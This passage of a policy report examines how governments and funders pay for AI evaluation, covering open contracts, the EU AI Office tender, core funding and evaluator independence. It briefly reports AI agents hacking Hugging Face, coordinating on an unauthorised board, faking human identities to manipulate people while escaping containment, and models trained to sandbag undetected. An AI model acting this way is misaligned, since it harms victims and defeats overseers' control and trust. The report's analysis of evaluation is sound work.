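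Both types used the same selection process. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the available budget determined the total score a firm needed to win. This allowed Howell and colleagues to compare firms just above and just below the award line, a method called regression discontinuity that Jacob and Lefgren also used for NIH grants. Their main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award before. They followed the firms until January 2023.

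| Effect of winning on a firm's chance of getting | Open award | Specified award |
|---|---|---|
| A later military contract outside the programme | +11.4 percentage points | No significant effect |
| Venture capital investment | +12 points | No significant effect |
| A patent | +8.9 points | No positive effect |
| Further awards from the same programme | No significant effect | Increase, weakly significant |

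The open awards achieved more with less money, paying about $50,000 for three months' work compared with $150,000 for nine months under the specified awards. The 11.4-point increase is large, since only about 17% of the firms in the sample later won a military contract outside the programme. But the confidence intervals are wide, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

The open competitions also attracted different firms, more often based near Silicon Valley or another centre of venture capital, which might have done well under any rules. To check this, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied to a specified competition before they tried an open one. Among these firms, an open award still raised the chance of a later military contract by about 15 percentage points. In a worst-case calculation, hidden differences between firms could explain about half of the gap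 in military contracts and venture investment. Specified topics also varied in how narrow they were, and winning a broader one had a better effect on patents than winning a narrower one.

The most likely explanation is that firms knew of useful technologies that the Air Force had not thought to ask for. The defence company Anduril won its first government contract through an open competition in 2019 and had received at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023.

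### Whether evaluators are like defence start-ups

Venture capital and patents are poor measures of success in AI evaluation. Many evaluators are nonprofits that will never seek venture capital, and patents have little place in safety testing. Later government purchases are a better measure, but they show only that a customer wanted the product. Unlike the Air Force, which can see whether a drone flies, an agency could buy an invalid biology test for years without noticing.

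The results also depend on firms that already had relevant technology or expertise. Open awards had a larger effect on later military contracts among firms outside the aerospace and defence industry, which could adapt technology they were developing for civilian customers. AI evaluation has fewer such firms, but cybersecurity training companies own realistic networks, exam boards know how to measure the difficulty of a question, and companies that run clinical trials can recruit hundreds of participants. An open competition might reach these organisations when a narrow specification written in the vocabulary of AI research would not.

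Repeat awards are harder to interpret. The Air Force considers it a failure when a small firm lives on successive research awards and never supplies anything the military uses. But a government that needs every new model tested wants experienced suppliers to come back. The same few suppliers may then keep running tests they designed themselves, with little reason to look for faults.

The Air Force study therefore supports leaving part of a government's evaluation budget open to suppliers' own ideas, but it doesn't support leaving the monthly running of an established test unspecified.

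### The European AI Office's tender

The European AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models and has bought outside help to assess their risks. Its tender was worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* divides the work into six lots. Five concern particular risks:

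- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats
- cyber offence
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks, such as the erosion of democratic processes

The sixth lot pays for software and cloud support to test AI agents. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, lists the CBRN and loss-of-control lots at €1.8 million each and the cyber lot at €2 million, which leaves about €3.5 million for the other three.

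The five risk lots follow a similar sequence of tasks, though the details vary by lot. Contractors first hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could happen and what level of capability should cause concern. They then build new tests, fit existing public ones into the same framework, and write a standard procedure and reporting template. The Commission can also order red-teaming and uplift studies as needed, and it receives regular briefings on new models and elicitation techniques.

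FAR.AI, a US research nonprofit, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names SecureBio and SaferAI as partners, and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. The consultancy Technopolis Group won the sociotechnical lot with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO and the nonprofit Algorithm Audit. The sociotechnical project runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028.

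Starting with the threat is a strength of this tender because the contractors do some of the research before anyone specifies the tests. However, the shared list of tasks does not include checking whether test scores predict anything outside the test. The closest work is in the CBRN lot, where SecureBio (2026) plans quality assurance and studies that calibrate models against experts.

The budget is also small for the amount of work. Split evenly over three years, the €1.8 million gives each of the six organisations in FAR.AI's group €100,000 a year. In the earlier example, the expert baseline for a 40-task cyber test cost $144,000. The contractors will probably have to choose between covering many threats and measuring a few well.

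Public purchasing is also slow. Bids were due on 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, and Technopolis held its first project meeting about five months later. Nobody writing a specification in 2025 could know which models would matter in 2028, so the services the Commission can order at short notice may be the most useful part of the tender.

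### What the buyer has to know

Somebody in government has to judge what contractors deliver. *Public contracting for private innovation* (Bruce, de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2019) compared two ways the US government funds research by companies. Under a grant, the government has little say once the project starts, whereas under a cooperative agreement it can monitor the work and take part in decisions. Cooperative agreements led to more patents than grants did, even after adjusting for how agencies chose between the two. The paper recommends cooperative agreements for early, uncertain projects, but only when government scientists with relevant expertise work near the company.

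This evidence is indirect, because neither arrangement is a purchase and a patent is a poor sign that a test is good. But the reasoning applies to contracts, because an official who cannot tell a good virology question from a bad one will either accept everything or demand the wrong changes.

Such officials are hard to find. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has advertised for someone to design and run evaluations of biological AI models, using a special hiring power for occupations in which its parent agency, NIST, has a "severe shortage of candidates". A government without such officials could hire an independent scientist to review each delivery, much as DSIT paid for a review of AISI's methods, but it would still need someone who understood the review.

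### The promise of later orders

Suppliers sometimes invest their own money in research because they expect the government to buy the result. Belenzon and Cioaca give the laser as an example. The US military funded several competing teams, and Hughes Research Laboratories demonstrated the first working laser in 1960. Commercial demand took years to develop, and in 1969 the Defense Department still accounted for 63% of the market. Its orders gave companies a reason to keep improving the technology.

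To measure this effect more generally, Belenzon and Cioaca matched government contracts to 4,323 US manufacturers between 1980 and 2015. Companies that do more research may also win more contracts, so Belenzon and Cioaca used changes in government spending that individual companies did not cause, including those that followed the end of the Cold War. They estimate that each extra $5 million in research contracts led to one additional scientific publication by the company's staff. They found no clear effect on patents.

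Belenzon and Cioaca (2025), in *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, extended the work to $4.2 trillion of contracts. Research contracts led firms to invest more of their own money in research, but this was mainly true of large firms that could also make the final product. The effect weakened as the government separated more research contracts from production contracts. This fits Che and colleagues' theory that the follow-on contract can be an inventor's best reward.

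Current US contracts for evaluations promise much less. In August 2025 NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) announced agreements with five suppliers, including the research contractor Battelle and the consultancy Deloitte. They had a ceiling of $3 million and ran for one year, with options for four more. But NIST buys the tests "on an as-needed basis", so the ceiling only limits what it can order and does not guarantee a supplier the income to hire a specialist such as a virologist. One supplier, SecureBio, had received orders for $331,800, or 11% of the ceiling, according to the record of NIST's *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* (2025).

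New laws could make demand steadier. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would set rules for independent audits and continuing risk assessments, with requirements that depend on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a framework that includes a federal testing role (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Neither was law by early December. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor, including one that would require outside audits.

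If evaluators could count on several rounds of testing a year, they could keep skilled staff between model releases and spread the cost of a cyber range over many customers. Belenzon and Cioaca's work suggests that large companies such as Deloitte would respond most, because they can afford to invest before orders arrive.

A law that only requires an audit creates demand for audits, whether or not they are accurate. Developers that have to pay for an audit may prefer the cheapest one the regulator will accept. Evaluators would have a commercial reason to improve their methods only if the regulator insisted on error estimates, evidence of validity and independent reruns.

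### Separating routine tests from new methods

A contract for routine retesting can specify the version of the test, the number of runs, the model's tools and computing budget, and how soon the supplier must report after getting access. The buyer can check each of these. The buyer should also keep the right to substitute a new test when the old one saturates. Otherwise, it may spend the last year of the contract paying for uninformative results.

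A contract to develop a new method needs different terms. A buyer that demands a validated elicitation method within 12 months will probably receive something with that label, whatever its quality. The buyer can instead specify the question, the staff time and a written report every six months, and let the supplier change its approach after each report. If the question itself is unclear, an open competition makes more sense. A fifth of the European tender's value would have paid for about 36 awards of €50,000, each close in size to the Air Force's open awards.

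Putting routine tests and research on new methods into one fixed-price contract is risky. A supplier that falls behind will tend to finish the tests and cut the research, because only the tests have deadlines.

### Publication, reuse and failure

Publication clauses determine whether anyone besides the buyer learns from the work. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes an audit of a Latin American government system that scored 3.9 million children for welfare risk. The auditors concluded that in practice it detected poverty. They delivered their report in March 2020, but neither it nor their later audit of a public employment system was ever published. The paper described the findings six years later without naming the country. Those systems were very different from frontier models, but a contract to test a frontier model could keep the results from the public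 in the same way.

A contract could give the supplier the right to publish its methods, results and error estimates after, say, 90 days. The buyer could remove test tasks and details that would help an attacker, but it would have to state what kind of material it had removed.

The European Commission will keep its new tests private, which helps keep them out of training data but makes them harder to reuse. The EU, the UK and the US are all paying for biology tests, and if each keeps its tests secret, they may pay for much the same questions three times. Some knowledge is still shared through suppliers. SecureBio works for both the Commission and CAISI, and it is bringing its existing Virology Capabilities Test to the European project.

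Contracts could also let other public evaluators use new tests under the same secrecy rules, and require publication of the tasks once a test is retired, so that outsiders can check them for faults. Technology may also help evaluators share tests. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research with a nonprofit on ways to evaluate a model when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential. If the research succeeds, one government could run another's test without seeing the questions.

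A supplier whose final payment depends on delivering a valid test has a strong reason to keep quiet if it discovers that the test is invalid. Paying for a completed study whatever it finds, as with a registered protocol, removes that reason. The Air Force's open awards worked somewhat like this, since the winner only had to deliver a report on what its research had found. A supplier could abuse such terms by doing little and reporting that nothing worked, so the contract should also require detailed records of the effort made.

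## Core funding for standing institutions

A team that wins a contract to test a new model needs secure computers, experienced staff and the developer's trust from the first day. Few contracts pay the team to build these up beforehand or to keep them afterwards, but core funding can pay for both.

### What is hard to buy project by project

In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, then studied how the agents had reasoned and worked together. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. No funder could have issued a call for this work, because nobody knew it would be needed.

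METR already had people thinking about the problem. A month earlier, according to its *Updates*, it had set out the questions an outside investigation should answer and the access such an investigation might need. Five weeks after the investigation came out, METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony on the incident.

Relations with developers also take time to build. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and in March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. By October, Anthropic had given six METR employees company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The earlier work probably made this easier, and an evaluator with a one-year grant might have run out of money before it got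 that far. However, Anthropic can require some redactions, and an evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill has a conflict of interest.

Security is hard to charge to any one project because every project needs it. In 2026 attackers stole a METR key for accessing public models and later probed its internet-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds a developer's secrets or working attacks needs people watching its systems even in months with no tests to run.

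Tests also need continual upkeep, which requires a permanent staff. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or its software can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to combine occasional deep assessments with reviews after every major release or incident, and to monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically.

Esposito and Zhang treat the validity of a benchmark as something that wears out. In their model, the variance of a score around a system's true quality is

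variance = V + σ²/B²

where *V* comes from systematic faults such as leaked answers, σ² is the basic level of random noise, and *B* is the benchmark's validity. If *B* halves as models master the easier tasks, the random part quadruples. The formula is an assumption and not a measurement, but it gives a reason to budget for upkeep from the start. They recommend a protected pool of tasks that somebody keeps refreshing, under public procedures and with sustained public or quasi-public money.

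Upkeep can cost more than the original test. In the earlier example of a 40-task cyber evaluation, the human baseline cost $3,600 per task. If models master half the tasks each year, human baselines for the 20 replacement tasks cost $72,000 a year. If the new tasks have to be hard enough to take an expert 40 hours each, the baselines cost $360,000 a year.

### What the work costs

METR reported in October 2026 that the Hugging Face investigation had used about $400,000 worth of AI model use in six days. It estimated that a rigorous two-month version would cost more than $10 million. At the six-day rate, two months of model use would cost about $4 million, so the estimate must include much heavier use or large additional costs.

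These are large sums for a nonprofit. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could use around $5 million in 2026. In August 2026, METR announced commitments of about $71 million over the preceding six months, enough to pay for seven two-month investigations and nothing else. Developers reduce METR's costs by supplying model access and usage credits, but an evaluator that depended on those credits would be less independent.

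A shortage of capable people may limit evaluation organisations more than a shortage of money. Häggström's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and similar organisations feel "woefully under-resourced". They are struggling to build benchmarks fast enough and to run all the evaluations that companies and governments request, while also developing the science. More money would help only as fast as they could find capable people.

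Uplift studies are expensive because they need many participants for a long time. Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 novices in 2025 for an eight-week laboratory trial of whether AI models helped them with biology tasks relevant to making viruses. It found no significant difference in how many completed the core tasks. Suppose a similar study paid each person $25 an hour for 20 hours a week. Participants' pay alone would be

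153 people × 8 weeks × 20 hours × $25 = $612,000

before anyone had paid for a laboratory, supplies or supervision. By the time Active Site published its results in 2026, developers had released stronger models. A standing institution could keep the laboratory and the protocol ready for another round, although it would still have to recruit and pay new participants.

Realistic cyber tests need software flaws that are not in any model's training data, and these can be very expensive. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for a set of previously unknown flaws that would let someone break into an iPhone, and up to $3 million for flaws in the Chrome browser. Most tests don't need flaws this valuable, and AI models now find many flaws themselves, which may have lowered prices. But buying a flaw and keeping it secret also leaves the software's users exposed. A better source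 is flaws that researchers have already reported to the software's maker and will publish once they are fixed. Makers and researchers will share these only with an evaluator they trust to keep them secret.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 with an initial £100 million and turned it into a permanent institute later that year. By January 2026 the institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That is up to £660,000 per technical employee, but the money also pays for computing, outside contracts and grants to other researchers.

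One result is Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which the institute released in May 2024. An evaluator supplies the tasks, a method for getting the model to attempt them, and a scoring rule. Inspect runs the test on almost any model, can isolate the model from other computers, and logs each step. Another team can then rerun the test with one setting changed and see what difference it makes. In January 2026 METR moved its time-horizon measurements from its own software to Inspect.

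A single project would have had little reason to maintain software for everyone else. Shared software could also be produced without core funding, as EleutherAI, which began as a group of volunteers, had already shown with its popular program for running benchmarks. The institute paid staff to keep extending Inspect as evaluators moved from simple questions to agents.

The institute has also built a long series of results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models over two years. Models' success rate on cyber tasks suitable for an apprentice had risen from about 10% in early 2024 to about 50%. Such a series is much more useful to a government than 30 unrelated reports, because the same organisation chose the tasks and knew how its methods had changed.

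Stable funding has not solved the hardest scientific problems. In a 2025 experiment, one team at the institute trained some models to underperform deliberately, and a second team could not reliably identify them. Further training brought out the hidden abilities quite well, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained this way, which made them look as if they had been deliberately underperforming.

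The institute has not solved containment either. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes an incident during the institute's own cyber tests in which AI agents created fake human identities and used them to try to manipulate people. To its credit, the institute published a report on the incident, but even with £66 million a year, it had failed to keep the agents it was testing under control. It also began without legal power to make companies hand over their models, so its access depended on their agreement.

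### The smaller US centre

Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for what is now the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At $1.30 to the pound, this is less than an eighth of the UK institute's later annual budget. The centre relies more on other organisations, such as the five suppliers from which NIST can order chemical and biological tests. It can also draw on other parts of the US government, whose spending doesn't appear in its budget.

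Even so, the centre has produced substantial evaluations. In 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones on performance, cost and security. A small centre can do this if it chooses a few subjects and buys in specialised tests, but it will find it harder to maintain software for the whole field or keep many lines of research going between releases.

Comparing the two bodies is not a fair test of core funding, because they differ in legal position, access to secret information and political instructions as well as in funding, and nobody has measured the quality of their evaluations on a common scale.

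### Evidence on core and competitive funding

Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018) studied papers by researchers in Japan, who could draw on either competitive project grants or block funding, which their institutions received for general use. Papers from competitive grants were more novel on average, but among junior researchers and women they were less novel than papers from block funding. This may be because people with less standing have to propose safer work to win grants.

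The researchers were not randomly assigned to one kind of funding. Someone with an unusual and expensive idea may apply for a competitive grant because block funding is too small, and the idea would then be wrongly attributed to the grant. The study also measured novelty, which is a poor guide to whether a test is valid. Its most relevant finding for an evaluation institution is that secure funding may matter most to people without a reputation, who are common in a young field.

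Comparisons between countries are also inconclusive. Auranen and Nieminen (2010) compared university systems in eight countries and found no straightforward relationship between how competitive the funding was and how efficiently universities produced papers. They could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction, because countries differ in so many other ways.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) analysed documents on 12 African AI evaluation projects from late 2022 to 2025. All 12 depended on time-limited resources. Five were capability benchmarks, for which researchers pieced together the computing they needed.

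| Project | Where the computing came from |
|---|---|
| Sunbird AI, Uganda | A Hewlett Foundation grant, for about 20 hours of processor time in one study |
| Lelapa AI, South Africa | Eight processors, through free Microsoft credits |
| SAfriSenti, South Africa | The researchers' institutions, plus some commercial cloud services |
| AfroBench | Credits from two providers |
| IrokoBench | Five short-term sources |

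None of the five documented computing beyond the current project, so none had secured the means to test the next generation of models. Adan and colleagues also looked for an organisation with dedicated computing, a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but found none. Kenya's AI Safety Institute came closest, with a team and a mandate but no dedicated computing on the public record. Adan and colleagues conclude that project money can support good individual evaluations but is poorly suited to lasting independent evaluation.

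This conclusion is plausible, but the study cannot show that core funding would have produced better results. It had no core-funded African evaluators for comparison, and a search for projects will mostly find temporary work. Adan and colleagues also count the ability to repeat tests as part of independence, so, as they acknowledge, some of the link between resources and independence follows from their definition.

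The second data set, which covers joint tests of AI models by ten government institutes in 2024 and 2025, complicates the argument. Kenya's institute designed new tasks on fraud and impersonation, but there is no record that it ran any models. There is no record that Canada's institute ran any either, although Canada is a rich country. A permanent institution can therefore still end up translating and analysing for somebody else's test, unless its funder and partners agree that it will run tests of its own.

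The causal evidence for core funding is weak. Nobody has given some evaluation organisations core funding and similar ones project grants, then compared the validity of their tests. The practical case is stronger, because somebody has to pay for security and upkeep between projects, but it doesn't show how much of the field's money should go to institutions.

### Thirty years of blind tests

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists spent decades trying to predict that shape from the chain's sequence. By the early 1990s, many groups had reported success on proteins whose structures they already knew. In 1994 John Moult, a computational biologist, and several colleagues started a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, to find out how good the methods were.

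CASP runs every two years. Laboratories that have determined a protein's structure, or are about to, hold back the result and give the organisers the sequence. Teams submit predictions, with about three days for automated systems and three weeks for people. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the real structures without knowing which team made which.

The main score, known as GDT, is calculated after laying the predicted shape over the real one as closely as possible:

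GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of their true position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction with 60%, 75%, 90% and 95% of its amino acids within the four distances scores 80. Because the score gives partial credit, it could show progress long before any method worked well.

On the hardest proteins, the best team's typical score never rose much above 40 between 2006 and 2016. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018. Its successor reached 87 in 2020, with a median of 92.4 across all the proteins, and Moult regarded about 90 as comparable with laboratory methods. Biologists accepted the result quickly because DeepMind could not have seen the answers and had not chosen the test.

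CASP stayed informative partly because every round used new proteins, so memorising old answers didn't help. The organisers also changed the questions once AlphaFold could predict the structures of most single proteins. In 2022 they gave more attention to groups of proteins that fit together, and added questions about RNA and how drug-like molecules attach to proteins.

CASP had no core funding. It depended mainly on NIH research grants, which the organisers had to renew, and on laboratories and assessors who contributed structures and time. Its history is evidence that repeated project grants can sustain a test for decades, but also that this arrangement is fragile. In 2025 the grant ran out without a renewal, and in August *Science* reported that the contest was close to ending, less than a year after the creators of AlphaFold had shared a Nobel Prize. TREC, the yearly test of search systems,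 had the advantage of a permanent home at NIST.

A test of biological weapons capability cannot copy CASP, because it has no safe source of right answers. A cybersecurity test could follow CASP more closely. An institution could collect software flaws that researchers have reported but not yet published, test models on them in the weeks before the fixes come out, and then publish the tasks and results. Each round would use new flaws, as CASP uses new proteins. The institution would need to run the models on secure computers, because sending an unpublished flaw to a company's ordinary online service could leak it.

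### Complacency, politics and a single funder

An institution with guaranteed funding can keep running the tests it knows how to run. It has staff trained in them and a series of results that would lose some of its value if the tests changed. Over time, it may also become reluctant to admit that an old test was invalid.

A fixed renewal date helps if the funder decides early and judges the quality of the institution's work. The funder could make a five-year award and review it after three and a half years, which leaves 18 months for an orderly closure if it decides not to renew. Reviewers could ask which tests the institution has retired, which errors it has corrected, and whether outsiders have reproduced its scores. Judging the institution by how many reports it wrote or models it tested would bring back the pressure for quantity that core funding should reduce.

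Brundage and colleagues propose a permanent "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees company accountants, with the power to withdraw accreditation. They also want funders to pay for public studies of audit quality. The proposed body would help catch complacency in private evaluators. Governments may be less willing to let it judge their own institutes, which is a reason to write outside review into an institute's founding terms.

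Both governments already exercise political control over their institutes. In February 2025 the UK government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The US government renamed its centre that June and, a month later, used its AI Action Plan to direct the centre to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points. Elected governments are entitled to set priorities for public bodies, but the danger is greater when a minister can also choose the method, delay an awkward result or remove the person responsible for it. A government could limit this danger by giving the institute's director a fixed term and setting a deadline for publishing all results except details that would help an attacker.

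Having several funders protects against a sudden loss. Suppose one funder supplies an institution's whole budget and has a 20% chance of leaving at renewal. The institution then has a 20% chance of losing everything. If three independent funders each supply a third and have the same chance of leaving, the chance of losing all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

The chance of losing at least one funder rises to about 49%, but an institution can usually survive losing a third of its budget. The average loss is 20% of the budget in both cases. Real funders tend to follow each other, so the protection is smaller than calculated here. Three funders may also each want their own reports. Staggered renewal dates and one shared report would help with both problems.

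A renewal review also has little force if the funder has no alternative to the institute. If a field has only one large public institute, closing it would leave the government without tests, and everyone involved would know this. The government could set aside 5% of the budget to pay rival teams to rerun the institute's tests and try to elicit more capability than it did. For the UK, that would be about £3.3 million a year.

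## Who pays the evaluator, and what that does to the findings

Whoever funds an evaluator may care what it finds, so a stable budget does not make the evaluator independent. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure emissions on three visits a year and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

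Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took all 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put a random half under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
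- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on accuracy.

To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated for each pollutant

difference = (auditor's reading − college's reading) / standard deviation of the colleges' readings

and averaged the results. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

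Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, often only just below it. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit when 59% did, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from choosing more honest firms. Factories under the new rules also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reductions came mostly from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

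All the changes were introduced together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. With back-checks but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors customers. And randomly assigned auditors would still skip measurements if the fee didn't cover the work.

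The experiment only partly applies to AI. A college could return to the same chimney about ten days later and measure what came out, whereas nobody has a true figure for a model's capabilities. The best-known AI evaluators are also not cheap contractors competing on price. But if-then commitments resemble pollution limits because a company's obligations depend on whether a result crosses a threshold. Outsiders could therefore look for a suspicious number of AI results just below those thresholds.

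### Influence without false reports

Money can also affect findings when nobody falsifies anything. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covered 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who had paid for them. Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable effectiveness results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions.

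Standard checks for bias did not explain the difference. Company-sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of these checks, and better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who received which treatment). A sponsor can influence the result before a study starts, by choosing a weak alternative to compare its drug with, or after it ends, by leaving disappointing results unpublished. But companies may also sponsor the drugs most likely to work, so sponsorship may not have caused the whole difference.

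An AI developer can shape an evaluation by deciding which risks the evaluator studies, how much time it gets and which version of the model it sees. An honest and careful evaluator could then give a correct answer to a question that suits the developer. Repeating the test would not reveal this problem, because a second team would get the same result.

FrontierMath shows how a funder can weaken trust in a benchmark even without proof that it influenced a score. OpenAI commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems. Epoch AI did not mention this when it introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. It disclosed OpenAI's support on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI later said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around then, and acknowledged that it should have negotiated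 harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. The difference from the December score could come from changes in the model, the computing power it used or the set of problems. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, and one of its later models did better on the hardest problems that the company couldn't see than on those it could. But readers in December needed to know who had paid for the test and who held the answers to judge a surprising score. Epoch AI could have avoided most of this problem by refusing a contract that kept the funder secret.

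### Fees, credits, access and jobs

Developers can influence evaluators most directly through fees. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers all its outside assessors payment, in money or in credits for using its models, which some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. This rule prevents a developer from openly buying a conclusion, but an assessor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the developer, just as Gujarat's auditors had a reason to please the firms that hired them.

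METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This policy is stricter than declining payment only for particular assessments. METR's money comes from foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office.

METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of developers' models. If a developer withdrew its free tokens, METR could pay to use the public models, although it would have less money for other work. It could not buy early access to an unreleased model or access to the developer's internal records, so a developer's control over access probably influences METR more than the free tokens do.

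The prospect of a job with the company being evaluated may also influence findings. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that one evaluator on METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this in its report, which lets readers take the conflict into account, but taking that person off the assessment would have removed it.

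### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, several AI companies promised to admit outside evaluators and give them access like an employee's. The METR team at Anthropic works there under that promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independent evaluators as those who hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

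*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the METR team publishes but can require redactions. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It used this right in November, after Anthropic redacted parts of its October assessment, saying the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent redaction, though outsiders still can't check the reasoning. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

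OpenAI's rules have become less restrictive. Under the contract terms it published in 2025, assessors needed its written approval before publishing, and results from unreleased models counted as its confidential information. In November 2026 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the four work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. The drug studies suggest paying close attention to who sets the scope of the assessments.

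Not all embedded evaluators are nonprofits. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025 the two companies announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training to help clients use Anthropic's Claude models. The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, calls for evaluators that have no other significant business with frontier AI companies, a condition Accenture doesn't seem to meet.

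A developer can also end a voluntary arrangement. Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. A bank cannot expel a supervisor whose report it dislikes, which weakens the comparison Anthropic's chief executive had made between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such close ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

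### The dispute over donors

An evaluator that refuses money from AI companies may still take money from people who own them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) chiefly objects that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that pay for supposedly independent evaluators. Staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the organisations that checked those companies.

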